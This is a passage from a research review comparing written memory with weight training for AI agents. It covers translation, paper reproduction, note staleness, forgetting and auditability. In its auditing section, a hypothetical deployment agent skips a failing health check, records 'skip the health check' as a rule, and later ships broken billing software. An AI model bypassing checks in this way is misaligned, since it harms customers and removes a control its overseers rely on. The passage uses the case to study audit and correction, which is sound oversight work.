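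Agents of this kind cleared between 179 and 183 of the 183 levels with Claude Opus 5, and between 34 and 42 with a much smaller Qwen model. The runs also differed in their prompts and other settings, and Wu and colleagues did not test prose and code memories under matched conditions. The study therefore explains well how code helps but does not measure how much.

Running a script against the log cannot catch every error. In one game, two markers move in mirrored directions, and the action that brings them together reverses from one level to the next. A script with the direction fixed for level four matches all of level four's log but fails on level five. Two agents fixed this by making the direction a required input to the script. On the next level, they tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. A third agent replaced the old value with the new one and failed again when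 the direction changed back. The agents could have written in their notes that the direction needs checking at every level, but none did.

Voyager built a growing library, but these agents abandoned 74 per cent of the 2,319 scripts they wrote before moving to a new level. They rewrote another 523 for a later level, keeping the parts that described the game and replacing the parts that described the old layout. When one script called another, both belonged to the same level in 597 of 630 cases. The agents could discard so much because the evidence remained in the log. Their prose notes, by contrast, only grew. In one file, a correct description of the player's size was 65 lines from a mistaken correction, and neither was marked to show which one the agent had withdrawn.

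### Rebuilding a result from its paper

A published paper is a written memory left by someone else. Reproducing its result in software is the closest task to building a laser from the early articles, though an agent in a test cannot contact the author.

In PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, agents must rebuild the work in 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. On a version that grades only the code agents write, *ReproAgent* (2026) reports scores of 19.8 out of 100 for the original basic agent and 73.7 for its own system, which keeps the method, training and evaluation code consistent. The newer system also used a newer Claude model, which must account for part of the rise.

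Writing most of the right code is easier than getting the right result. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, covers 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. An agent gets the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the scientific software it needs. Afterwards the examiners delete all its results, run its code again from the beginning and mark only what comes out. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and the agent earns a share sᵢ of it, the score is

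R = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where the weights add up to one. A full reproduction needs a score above 0.9.

The ten agents included some using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their average scores ranged from 27.5 to 59.1 per cent, but the best agent fully reproduced only 13 papers, and 71 papers were not reproduced by any agent. Agents often built a reasonable model and ran it, then failed to show that the output supported the paper's claim. An expert had first solved every task, so all were possible, but that expert may have known things that were not in the paper or the instructions.

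Other studies have examined what papers leave out. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents could recover many social-science results from a paper's text and data. Many of the remaining differences came from missing details, such as how the researchers had coded a variable or which cases they had excluded. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) judged that papers give enough information to write the code only 37.3 per cent of the time.

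In astronomy, *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) examined 13 papers from *Nature* and found that 11 were ambiguous enough to be reproduced in more than one way. For one paper, agents found twelve workable ways to calculate a distance. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. Even an agent that reached 2.70 could have reasoned differently from the original researchers.

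Agents can use other sources to recover some details missing from a paper. The system in *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows Collins's three types of tacit knowledge but defines each by what an agent needs to recover it. For relational knowledge, it reads the code of papers that the target paper cites. For somatic knowledge, it runs its own code and learns from the errors. For collective knowledge, it rebuilds groups of similar papers and looks for practices they share. On 40 machine-learning papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10.04 per cent on average.

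These definitions are narrower than Collins's. Debugging a program has little to do with the body, and the system counts a detail as tacit only if an agent can recover it with enough code and feedback. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much knowledge nobody can recover this way. The result does show that much of what machine-learning papers omit is written down elsewhere or can be found by running the code.

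Some of the missing knowledge may already be in the weights. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that every agent it tested did worse on newer papers. It suggests that training data contain less about recent work, though newer papers also tend to need more computing power.

An agent's own code and logs are better material to learn from than a paper. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) uses a skill file that requires the agent to record its evidence for each result and run checks before marking the result as matched. All twelve runs met the file's own standard for completion. A later agent reading such a record would have the code, the settings and the evidence that they worked, most of which readers of the early laser articles lacked.

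### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang is an Indonesian language with so few speakers and so little published text that language models learn almost none of it in training. But it has a 500-page grammar book, which makes it a good test of whether a model can learn a large skill from its context window. In early experiments, models could translate Kalamang after reading the book.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book helps a model translate. They separated its translated examples from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also trained a small translation model on the example sentences. They scored translations by how closely the words and letter sequences matched a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match.

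| Material | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with a gloss for each word | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Small model trained on the example sentences | 34.2 | 28.6 |

The book's examples alone did nearly as well as the whole book, with less than a fifth of the text. The explanations alone did better than no material, but Aycock and colleagues found they could predict the scores from how many of the test's words appeared in the material. They concluded that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra vocabulary.

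Training had no clear advantage either. The small model did as well as Gemini did with the book in one direction and worse in the other. Training Gemini on the sentences gave lower scores than putting them in its context window.

Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1. On a slightly different measure, the model scored 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. They also tested Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria, and had a linguist who did not know Kanuri translate some of the same sentences using the book and a dictionary. The linguist did about as well as the model, and both did far worse than native speakers, so the book may be part of the difficulty, along with how models read it.

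More recent work suggests that models have trouble working out how the rules apply. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, gave models dictionary entries and the grammar rules relevant to each sentence in Xibe, spoken in China, or Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One version of the prompt listed the rules. The other went through the sentence step by step, showing which words belonged together and which rule applied at each point, though the model still had to fill in the meanings. On Chintang, the steps raised one small model's score by 23.4 points on a 100-point scale, as graded by an AI judge.

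This resembles Ryle's chess player, who can recite every maxim but does not know which one fits the position. The step-by-step version supplied that judgement, using sentence structures from an annotated collection. Pei and colleagues then trained models to produce the same kind of analysis themselves. The gains were smaller and less consistent, because the models learned the format of the analysis but often got its content wrong.

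*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) used artificial languages with exact grammars to avoid the irregularities of real ones. Translation accuracy still fell markedly as the grammar grew and the sentences got longer. An agent that can run code might avoid this problem by writing a program to apply the grammar, but real languages rarely have such complete rules.

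These results suggest that agents should keep several worked examples beside each rule in their own notes. The experiments with real languages mostly used older or smaller models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may make better use of explanations.

### Judgement and taste

An editor may reject a paragraph without being able to say what is wrong with it. Developers can try to capture this kind of judgement in a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a frozen model applies. They can also train a preference model, which learns from pairs of answers where a person has chosen the better one. The model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the weights so that the predicted chance of a person preferring A to B,

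1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

fits the choices people made. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Nobody has to explain a choice for the model to learn from it, but nobody can read the resulting standard in the weights either.

Rubrics work well when experts can say what counts as a good answer. PAPERBENCHX uses 3,168 criteria, with a median of 38 per paper, and has a language model judge those that need interpretation. Building and checking each task, including its rubric, took about ten hours of expert work. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts can put tacit judgement into skill files precisely, but they cite no experiment that compares such a file with training.

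There is little evidence on whether agents can learn taste from files. Skill files raised scores on SkillsBench's five media production tasks by 24.1 points, but automatic tests graded those tasks, and they can check a video's format more easily than whether anyone would enjoy it. The screenwriting rules described earlier captured one habit of professional writers rather than quality, and the search for an instruction to reduce sycophancy found no improvement.

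The Kanuri study compares meaning and style more directly. Native speakers compared translations without knowing who had made them, and the researchers put the results on a scale where 100 means a translation was as likely to be chosen as a native speaker's. GPT-4.1 scored between 7 and 15 for naturalness and between 21 and 35 for meaning, which an English speaker judged after translation back into English. The book and dictionary conveyed what words meant better than how people would say something. The linguist also did poorly on naturalness, scoring only 12. These results fit Collins's view that speakers learn what sounds right by living among other speakers.

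A direct test of rubrics against preference models would start with several hundred choices one editor made between paired examples of work. One model would write a rubric from these choices, a second would be trained on them, and a third would have the pairs and choices in its context window. The first model would use its rubric, and all three would predict which example the editor would choose in each new pair. The editor would also judge some pairs twice, because no method can be expected to match the editor's choices more often than the editor repeats them. If the model with the rubric were much less accurate than the trained model, but the model with the pairs in context were not, the result would favor storing examples of good and bad work instead of descriptions of it.

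### Perception, timing and movement

Most tests of written memory do not limit how long the agent can think. ARC-AGI-3 and much of Pokémon do not advance until the agent moves. A fast video game may show 60 frames a second, so an agent that takes two seconds to read its notes and choose an action misses 120 frames and may jump too late, however good its notes are.

An agent can store a skill that depends on timing as a program. It can write a short script that monitors a number and presses a button when the number passes a threshold, then adjust the threshold between attempts. The skill is in the script, and the computer runs it, so the language model does not have to react quickly.

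This works only if the program can get the number it needs. Wu and colleagues' agents could write scripts to read the game because the log recorded the colour of every cell. A camera image of a grease ring gives a program no such record. Labelled pictures of good and bad rings would help only if the model can distinguish them with its current weights.

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands, often many times a second. Text can specify which object to pick up, the order of steps, or that the robot's camera sits two centimetres too far to the left, but it cannot easily describe how hard to grip a wet glass. Voyager avoided this problem because its programs called ready-made commands for moving and digging. In SkillsBench, skill files raised the pass rate on tasks about industrial and physical systems by 15.7 points, but these tasks also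 avoided the problem because the agents worked at a terminal and did not have to move anything.

The best evidence on movement so far comes from Tu's experiment with a simulated robot arm, in which looking up past lessons helped far more than training on them. But guiding the arm to a cube mainly requires the right correction to its position, and the advantage was small and uncertain on a harder task. A stronger test would use a skill that depends on speed or touch, such as catching a ball or fitting a plug. It would give the same practice record to two agents, one that writes notes and programs and one that trains its weights.

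| Skill | Best written form | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, tool quirks and conventions | Short skill files with scripts, settings and exact formats | Strong for files that people wrote or selected; moderate for files made from an agent's verified attempts |
| Rules of an unfamiliar world | Programs that the agent can run against a complete log | Moderate: detailed records of seven runs, but no matched comparison with prose |
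| Rebuilding a published result | Working code with its settings, logs and checks | Strong that papers alone often fall short; moderate that related code and test runs fill many gaps |
| Translating a little-known language | Translated examples and a dictionary, with worked analyses where available | Strong for examples over explanations in older models; untested in the strongest recent ones |
| Judgement and taste | Rubrics where experts can state the criteria; otherwise examples of good and bad work | Weak: mostly indirect, with no matched test against a preference model |
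| Perception, timing and movement | Programs that measure or control; labelled pictures; corrections to position | Weak: one simulated robot arm, and little on speed or touch |

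## Whether what was learned stays correct and findable

Most experiments on learning from files test an agent soon after it has written or received the files. An agent that works at a company for a year also has to keep its notes accurate as the company's systems change, and find the right note among hundreds. A model that learns through weight updates has a different problem, because each round of training can damage what it learned in earlier rounds.

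### Turning failures into checked rules

In *The components of agent memory*, Anthropic examined how well its models maintain their own notes. In one experiment, which used the database task from Continual Learning Bench, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database and received the correct answer after each one. Each question began a new session, with only a folder of notes carried over.

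Learning from a mistake on this task takes four steps. The agent records that its answer was wrong, guesses why, tests the guess, and writes the result as a rule for later questions. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 stopped at guessing and left its untested guesses in scattered files. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one document and began marking which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model to complete all four steps, and most of its entries included both a rule and how it knew the rule was right.

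The Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* reports that, with notes, the average reward rose from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5 and from 0.655 to 0.838 for the newer Opus 5.5. The newer model gained less because it did better without notes. This is some evidence against Letta's forecast that better models will gain more from written memory, but each model wrote its own notes, and Letta's claim is about models reading the same notes.

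Older models needed more guidance. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, and an instruction to read them and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without a reminder. Strict rules could hurt stronger models. When the researchers told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of their notes.

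### A wrong note and its correction

Anthropic also gave models a notes folder while they played Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which badges mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It kept a file for every battle, item and character, and these went out of date as the game progressed. At one point it started a fourth main folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

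At the same stage, Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. It left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out. But Fable 5 is a far stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show that having fewer files caused the better result.

One of Fable 5's rules was also doubtful. After seven balls had failed to catch a Magikarp, it changed the timing of its button presses and caught one immediately. Like the early laser builders, it then recorded what it believed had mattered, listing the timing change as the remedy for three failures in a row. Catching depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

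Another note gave the wrong location for a landmark. The road to the next city runs through Mount Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Players can drop down a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark and recorded that the building was east of the mountain, when it was to the west. When Claude left the building, it therefore noted that it had finished with Mount Moon. It then dropped off the ledge, back onto the road it had come by. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided that it had gone too far west and kept the wrong note.

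The researchers compared two ways of continuing. In one, a consolidation run checked the notes against the session log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. Claude then went straight back to Mount Moon and reached the next city. In the other, Claude kept the wrong note, fell back onto the earlier road three times and never reached the city. This is a single comparison, but it shows why it is worth keeping a log that records what happened as well as how Claude interpreted it at the time. A harness that deletes old logs, as Claude Code does, can no longer check notes against them.

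### Prepared notes or raw logs

Consolidation can also build a wiki of linked topic pages. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote and merged pages, and checked their claims against the originals. The researchers then asked 25 questions and graded the answers against a list of criteria.

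| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, though building the wiki took a lot of compute. The wiki helped more with 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which needed information from several documents. Claude scored 87 per cent on these with the wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. The wiki gave no clear benefit on a legal task where a search could usually find each answer in a single document. On another, the wiki was larger than the ten documents it was built from, at 203 kilobytes compared with 115.

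Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues that strong models don't need most of this preparation. The article is from Hatchery, which sells software for agents. Hatchery let an agent search its own event log and query it as a database. Kumar reports that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing for strong models. Kumar reasons that a memory system has to decide what to keep before it knows the question, while an agent with the full log can decide afterwards.

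A small experiment partly supports this claim. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, compared several methods on 152 questions about one 419-turn conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context window | 74 | 92 | 95 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts in advance | 78 | 80 | 95 |
| Zep, which builds a graph of facts in advance | 43 | 51 | 87 |
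| Pi, an agent that searches the raw file | 63 | 91 | 99 |

Extracting facts in advance beat reading the whole conversation only for the weakest model, which was also poor at searching. Pi's lead with Opus 5.5 came mostly from photo captions that the other methods did not receive. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on photos, Pi scored 100 per cent, against 99 for the whole conversation and for Mem0. But Pi was cheaper, at 4.6 cents a question. Mem0 cost 7.4 cents a question after an initial $25.88, so with this model it could never become cheaper than Pi.

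Peng also had models read each other's stores. Opus 5.5 scored 87 per cent with the Zep graph it had written itself, but only 45 per cent with the one GPT-4o-mini had written. This limits how much a new model can improve results from old notes, because it can't recover what a weaker model left out of them. A company that has kept its logs can have the new model rewrite the notes from those logs.

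Kumar's results and Anthropic's may both be right, since the tasks differed. Peng's questions were about what people had said or done, and the whole conversation fit in the context window. Anthropic's company files came to about 420 million tokens, and its wikis helped most when an answer drew on several documents. In the database task, no log contained the rules until Claude tested its guesses. Kumar also proposes layers of summaries above a log that never changes, rather than raw logs alone, which is close to Anthropic's design.

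### Facts that change

Suppose the company changes status 9 to mean orders paid by invoice. An agent with the old note would leave those sales out of revenue, while one without it might look up the code and get the total right.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such changes with tasks whose correct tool switched partway through. After the switch, an agent that only added notes succeeded on 21.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.9 per cent with no memory and 95.0 per cent with a memory that withdrew contradicted notes. The results were nearly the same when the tasks involved reading real files.

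They also give a condition for when notes do more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η the chance that it then follows the note, and b the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. Having notes is worse than having none when

ξη > b

If the agent retrieves an outdated note half the time and follows it 80 per cent of those times, it loses 40 percentage points of accuracy, and its other notes must add at least that much to compensate. A fixed program chose the actions in these simulations. A language model might doubt an old note and follow it less often, which would reduce the harm.

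TEPA decides when to withdraw a note by counting how often later evidence has supported it (s) and contradicted it (f). It estimates the note's reliability as

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

and withdraws the note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, a note with ten successes behind it would survive 24 contradictions. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note if its recent success rate falls to about a third. Withdrawn notes go into an archive, where people can still inspect them.

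The method has to detect when two notes are about the same thing, which is easy for a status code and harder for general advice. In a test with changing user preferences, it did about as well overall as using no memory.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested real language models on facts that change. A user gave the agent a fact, such as an agreed refund, and revised it in a later session. The agent then had to act on the latest version. The table gives the share of these tasks that GPT-4.1-mini completed with each of three kinds of memory.

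| Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of past sessions by similarity | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| Summary that a model rewrites each session | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| List of facts, with new values replacing old ones | 95% | 75% | 100% |

Retrieval did badly because it returned old and new values side by side without marking which was current. Adding retrieval to the list of facts made the list less reliable by bringing back the old values. When the agent had the complete history in order, it could see which value came last and succeeded on at least 95 per cent of tasks.

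Retrieval supplied the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A human check of the scoring suggests the true number is slightly higher than 30. These results come from GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, but a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same overall pattern.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that this kind of damage can build up unnoticed, because tests that score only the current answer don't reveal it. To detect it, a company has to repeat old tasks from time to time, with and without the notes.

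### What later lessons push out

Replacing old values in memory keeps facts current, but each rewrite can also lose something the agent still needs. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that rewrote their memory as they worked. When a website rejected an action, the agent received an error message explaining why. The message was still in memory two steps later in 25.6 per cent of runs, and five steps later in 0.8 per cent. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory.

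A similar problem occurred in one of Anthropic's legal tests, where several agents wrote to a shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. The briefing based on that table covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage rose after Claude revised the procedure so that each contract had its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word.

Rewriting can also remove a skill. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash one kind of task after another, without telling it when the kind changed. The weights stayed frozen, and three methods improved the prompt, the notes or the harness. For each kind of task, let B be the score at the start, A the score just after the agent has practised it, and E the score at the end of the sequence. Then

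gain = A − B

forgetting = A − E, or zero if the score has not fallen

In one sequence, users first made requests with details missing, and the agent had to ask for them. Users then made similar requests with every detail included, and needless questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised the score on the first kind of request from 53.8 to 69.3 per cent. By the end of the second kind, the score on the first had dropped to 56.3, losing 13.0 of the 15.5 points gained. A single rule to ask if a detail is missing and otherwise act would have covered both kinds, but GEPA had rewritten the instruction to ask as an instruction to act.

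Lack of space caused other losses. In another sequence, the tasks changed from database queries to software tools, and GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one (1,034 characters). A four-point gain on one of the databases disappeared by the end of the sequence.

ReasoningBank keeps each lesson as a separate note and retrieves the one most similar to the new request. Across all the sequences, it did less damage to other tasks than GEPA (1.9 points against 4.3) but also gained less from practice (3.3 points against 6.2). It could not reliably separate the two kinds of request above, because users worded them almost identically. In 52 per cent of the cases where the agent should have asked a question, ReasoningBank retrieved a note from the kind where the agent should have acted.

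All three methods still left the agent better on average than at the start, by 1.4 to 3.7 points. Chen and colleagues did not compare these methods with weight training, so their results show that an agent using written memory can forget, but not whether it forgets less than it would with training.

An agent can avoid these losses by keeping every instruction, but it may then have too many to follow. Claude Code's documentation warns that adherence falls as instruction files get longer, according to 机器之心. Even a low rate of error adds up. If an agent follows each rule 98 per cent of the time, and its lapses are independent, the chance that it follows all n rules on a task is

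0.98ⁿ

This is 67 per cent for 20 rules and 13 per cent for 100. Consolidation can shorten the file that loads every time by moving details elsewhere and linking to them. The agent then has to retrieve those details when it needs them, and it can fail to, as often happened in Continual-ARC.

### Forgetting in the weights

Training on new examples can damage old skills that use the same weights, as with the penguins and robins described earlier. A tiny model shows how. Suppose it computes

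y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights are 1. It correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Its developers then train it on one new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Since x₂ is zero, the training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would have made both answers right, but training on the new example alone cannot change w₂.

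Mixing in old examples would lead this model to the solution that fits both, but developers must have kept suitable examples, which is another use for logs. Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ its importance and λ the strength of the penalty, training minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L is the loss on the new task. This method needs no old examples during the new training, but it may settle on a compromise. If the penalty counts as much as the new loss in the tiny model, w₁ stops at 2. The old input then gives 3 instead of 2, and the new one gives 2 instead of 3.

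Developers can also put new lessons in separate adapters and leave the original weights unchanged. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that this reduces forgetting, but that the system may choose the wrong adapter and that adapters may conflict when developers merge them.

The type of training also matters. The research that Dorovatas and colleagues cite on learning from a model's own attempts suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model usually imitates answers that someone else has written. One explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour less. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40 per cent of the time, by method B 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. If reinforcement learning only removes the failures, the model will use A 80 per cent of the time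 and B 20 per cent. If developers fine-tune it on answers that all use B, it will use B every time. Both models now always succeed, but the second has moved further from its old behaviour. A standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the old probability of each method and pᵢ the new one. It is 0.69 for the first model and 2.30 for the second.

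Small changes can still add up over a long sequence of tasks, because each round of training starts from the previous model rather than the original. The earlier results of Tiwari and colleagues and of Chen, Yang and colleagues both show that learning from a model's own attempts doesn't guarantee that later rounds go well. Reinforcement learning may therefore be safer for a single update but not for a model that developers update every month.

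### The cost of repairing a mistake

Correcting a note is usually easy once someone has found it. *Magnolia* (2026) describes an agent for computational chemistry that copied an outdated setting from its memory into its work. Once the entry was corrected, the agent passed every check on the task, with no change to the model. The repair takes longer if the mistake has spread. When status 9 gets a new meaning, someone has to correct both the note and any saved script that still filters out that status code.

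Developers can't correct a trained model by editing one line. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that once training has spread a lesson across the weights, it is hard to tell what the lesson affects or to delete it. Even a successful edit to one fact can damage unrelated abilities. Developers therefore have to prepare new examples, train again, and test the old skills as well as the corrected one. They can remove a mistake that has its own adapter by removing the adapter, but if the adapter holds 200 lessons and one is wrong, they also lose the 199 that were right.

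Correcting notes costs little, but using them adds to the cost of every task. In one of Mishra and Mishra's customer-support tests, an episode cost 0.046 cents with no memory, 0.066 cents with a list of facts and 0.126 cents with the full history. The list's extra 0.02 cents per episode would take nearly six million episodes to add up to the $1,180 of GPU time for the trained student model in Continual-ARC, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

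A company that discovers its agent learned a wrong rule in training can add a correcting note while it prepares the next round of training. The agent then has the old rule in its weights and the correction in its context window, and it may not always follow the correction.

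## What written memory gives an auditor

Correcting a note takes seconds, but an auditor first has to find it and show that it caused the problem. The auditor may be an outside inspector, a security team or a manager investigating odd revenue figures. An agent is auditable to the extent that this person can read what it has learned, trace each lesson to a session or a person, test the lesson's effect, correct or delete it, and approve new lessons before the agent uses them.

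### A bad line in a deployment agent's memory

Suppose an agent deploys new versions of a company's billing software. After each deployment it should run a health check, which confirms that the new version responds. One night the check times out because a backup has slowed the database. The agent retries without the check, and the deployment goes through. The agent then adds a line to its memory: "Billing: skip the health check, it times out." Three weeks later it deploys a broken version, and customers can't pay. An auditor could investigate the failure as follows.

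1. Read. The auditor searches the agent's notes for "health check" and finds the line.
2. Trace. The change history shows which session added the line, and when. That session's log shows the time-out, and the database team confirms that a backup was running.
3. Test. On a copy of the system that no customer uses, the auditor gives the agent the same deployment ten times with the line and ten times without it, keeping the model and all the other notes the same. The agent skips the check nine times with the line and never without it.
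4. Correct. The auditor restores the earlier version of the file, or writes a better note: "The health check can time out during the nightly backup. Wait and run it again."
5. Delete. The auditor looks for summaries and scripts that repeat the bad advice, and removes it there too.
6. Approve. The company makes the deployment rules read-only for the agent, so that a person has to accept any later change.

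Step 3 repeats the runs because a difference between single runs could be due to chance. If the line had no effect, the probability that all nine skips would fall among the ten runs with the line would be about 1 in 17,000.

Suppose that, instead of keeping notes, the company trains the model every month on its successful deployments. The deployment without a health check is one of 5,000 training examples. The table shows what the auditor can do when the training is stored in a LoRA adapter and when it changes all the weights.

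| Operation | LoRA adapter | Full set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read | No text to read; the auditor has to infer the lesson from behaviour | The same |
| Trace | Records show which training run made the adapter, but not which example taught the habit | The same, and later runs may have altered the habit |
| Test | Detach the adapter and rerun the task, which removes everything it taught | Go back to last month's model, or train again without the suspect example |
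| Correct | Train a replacement adapter | Train the model further and retest its old skills |
| Delete | Remove the adapter, unless developers have merged it into the model | Train again from an earlier model, or try to remove the lesson by unlearning |
| Approve | Test the adapter before attaching it | Test the model before release |

Going back to last month's model would show that something in the new batch caused the skipped checks, but not what. The exact equivalent of deleting one line is to train again without one example. The auditor would need several full training runs to do this, since two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, and would also have to suspect the right example. Testing before release has a similar weakness, because testers find only the problems they think to look for.

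### What current products record

The deployment example assumes that somebody kept a change history. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a product that keeps one automatically. Every change to a note, including deletion, creates a new version. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the record gives the time, the kind of change, and whether a session, a user, an API key or another program made it. When an agent makes the change, the record identifies the session but not the person who started it, so the auditor has to look that person up separately. The session's event log also includes the agent's reads, which helps the auditor establish whether the agent had opened the file before the bad deployment.

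Because there is no restore command, a developer undoes a change by fetching the old version and writing its text back. This creates another version, so the history contains both the mistake and its reversal. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and keeps a note's recent versions longer if the note still exists. If the agent had deleted its line about the health check and the investigation had begun two months later, the evidence might be gone unless the company had exported it.

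Letta stores an agent's memory in git, the software programmers use to track changes to code. Letta's *MemFS* explains that git permanently records every edit to the memory. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) argues that coding agents should keep their memory in the same repository as the code, because the reasons for a change are otherwise lost when the session ends. With other tools, such as Anthropic's memory tool, a change history exists only if the developer's own software keeps one.

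Approving notes before agents use them takes some extra work, because agents can write to an attached store by default. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside stores for individual users that they can also write to. A company could have agents draft notes in one store and have a person copy the good ones to a read-only store. Consolidation already allows this kind of review, because it puts the reorganised notes in a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so someone can compare the two before switching the agents over.

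A history of edits does not always explain them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, argues that accountability also requires a record of a note's sources, the circumstances in which the agent retrieved it, any conflicts with other notes, and its later influence. *Always-On Agents* points out that nobody can add this information afterwards. If the harness did not record the sources when the agent wrote the note, an auditor can inspect the note as it is now but can only guess which note led to a past action. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that an agent may cite only some of the sources that support a note, so a note that looks unfounded may be sound.

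An auditor often needs to know what the agent believed on a particular day. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory that stores each fact with its source and the period in which it held. In one example, a user says that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14, but an old document gives version 12. The memory keeps the document's claim for audit but never shows it to the agent. When a log later records a move to version 16, the memory marks the version 14 entry as ended but does not erase it. With this memory, the agent correctly answered 69 of 93 questions about earlier dates, compared with 27 using Mem0, which overwrites old values, and 74 using the full history.

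The full history was therefore slightly better for looking back. LEDGER was better at keeping unreliable sources from misleading the agent, with 62 correct answers out of 67, compared with 31 for the full history. But Islam and colleagues wrote the test and built into it the same ranking of sources that LEDGER uses.

Rerunning every task with each note removed in turn would take far too much compute. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a check for coding agents that takes less. After a turn, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the notes that were in the context window and labels each as followed in a way that changed the work, violated, not applicable, or without visible effect. These labels are a model's judgment, so they are better for choosing which notes to test by removal than for replacing that test.

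### Deleting a note and its copies

Suppose the agent had also saved a customer's password in a note. Anthropic lets the company redact the note's old versions once it has replaced or deleted the current one. Redaction blanks the text and the file's path but keeps the record of who changed the note and when. It doesn't remove any copies of the password the agent may have saved in other notes.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave an agent a secret code, had the system build a summary of its memory, and then deleted the original record. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked once for the deleted code, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, revealed it in about two-thirds of cases, while the matched agent never did. In another test, no complete copy of the code remained, but separate notes contained its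 parts and a public rule specified how to combine them. Three small models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

Recovery fell to zero when the system used its log of each summary's sources to find every summary based on the deleted record, then rebuilt those summaries without it. The summaries in the main test copied the records word for word, so the test shows how deletion can fail but not how often it fails in a real product. The fix also depended on a complete log, which a product may not have.

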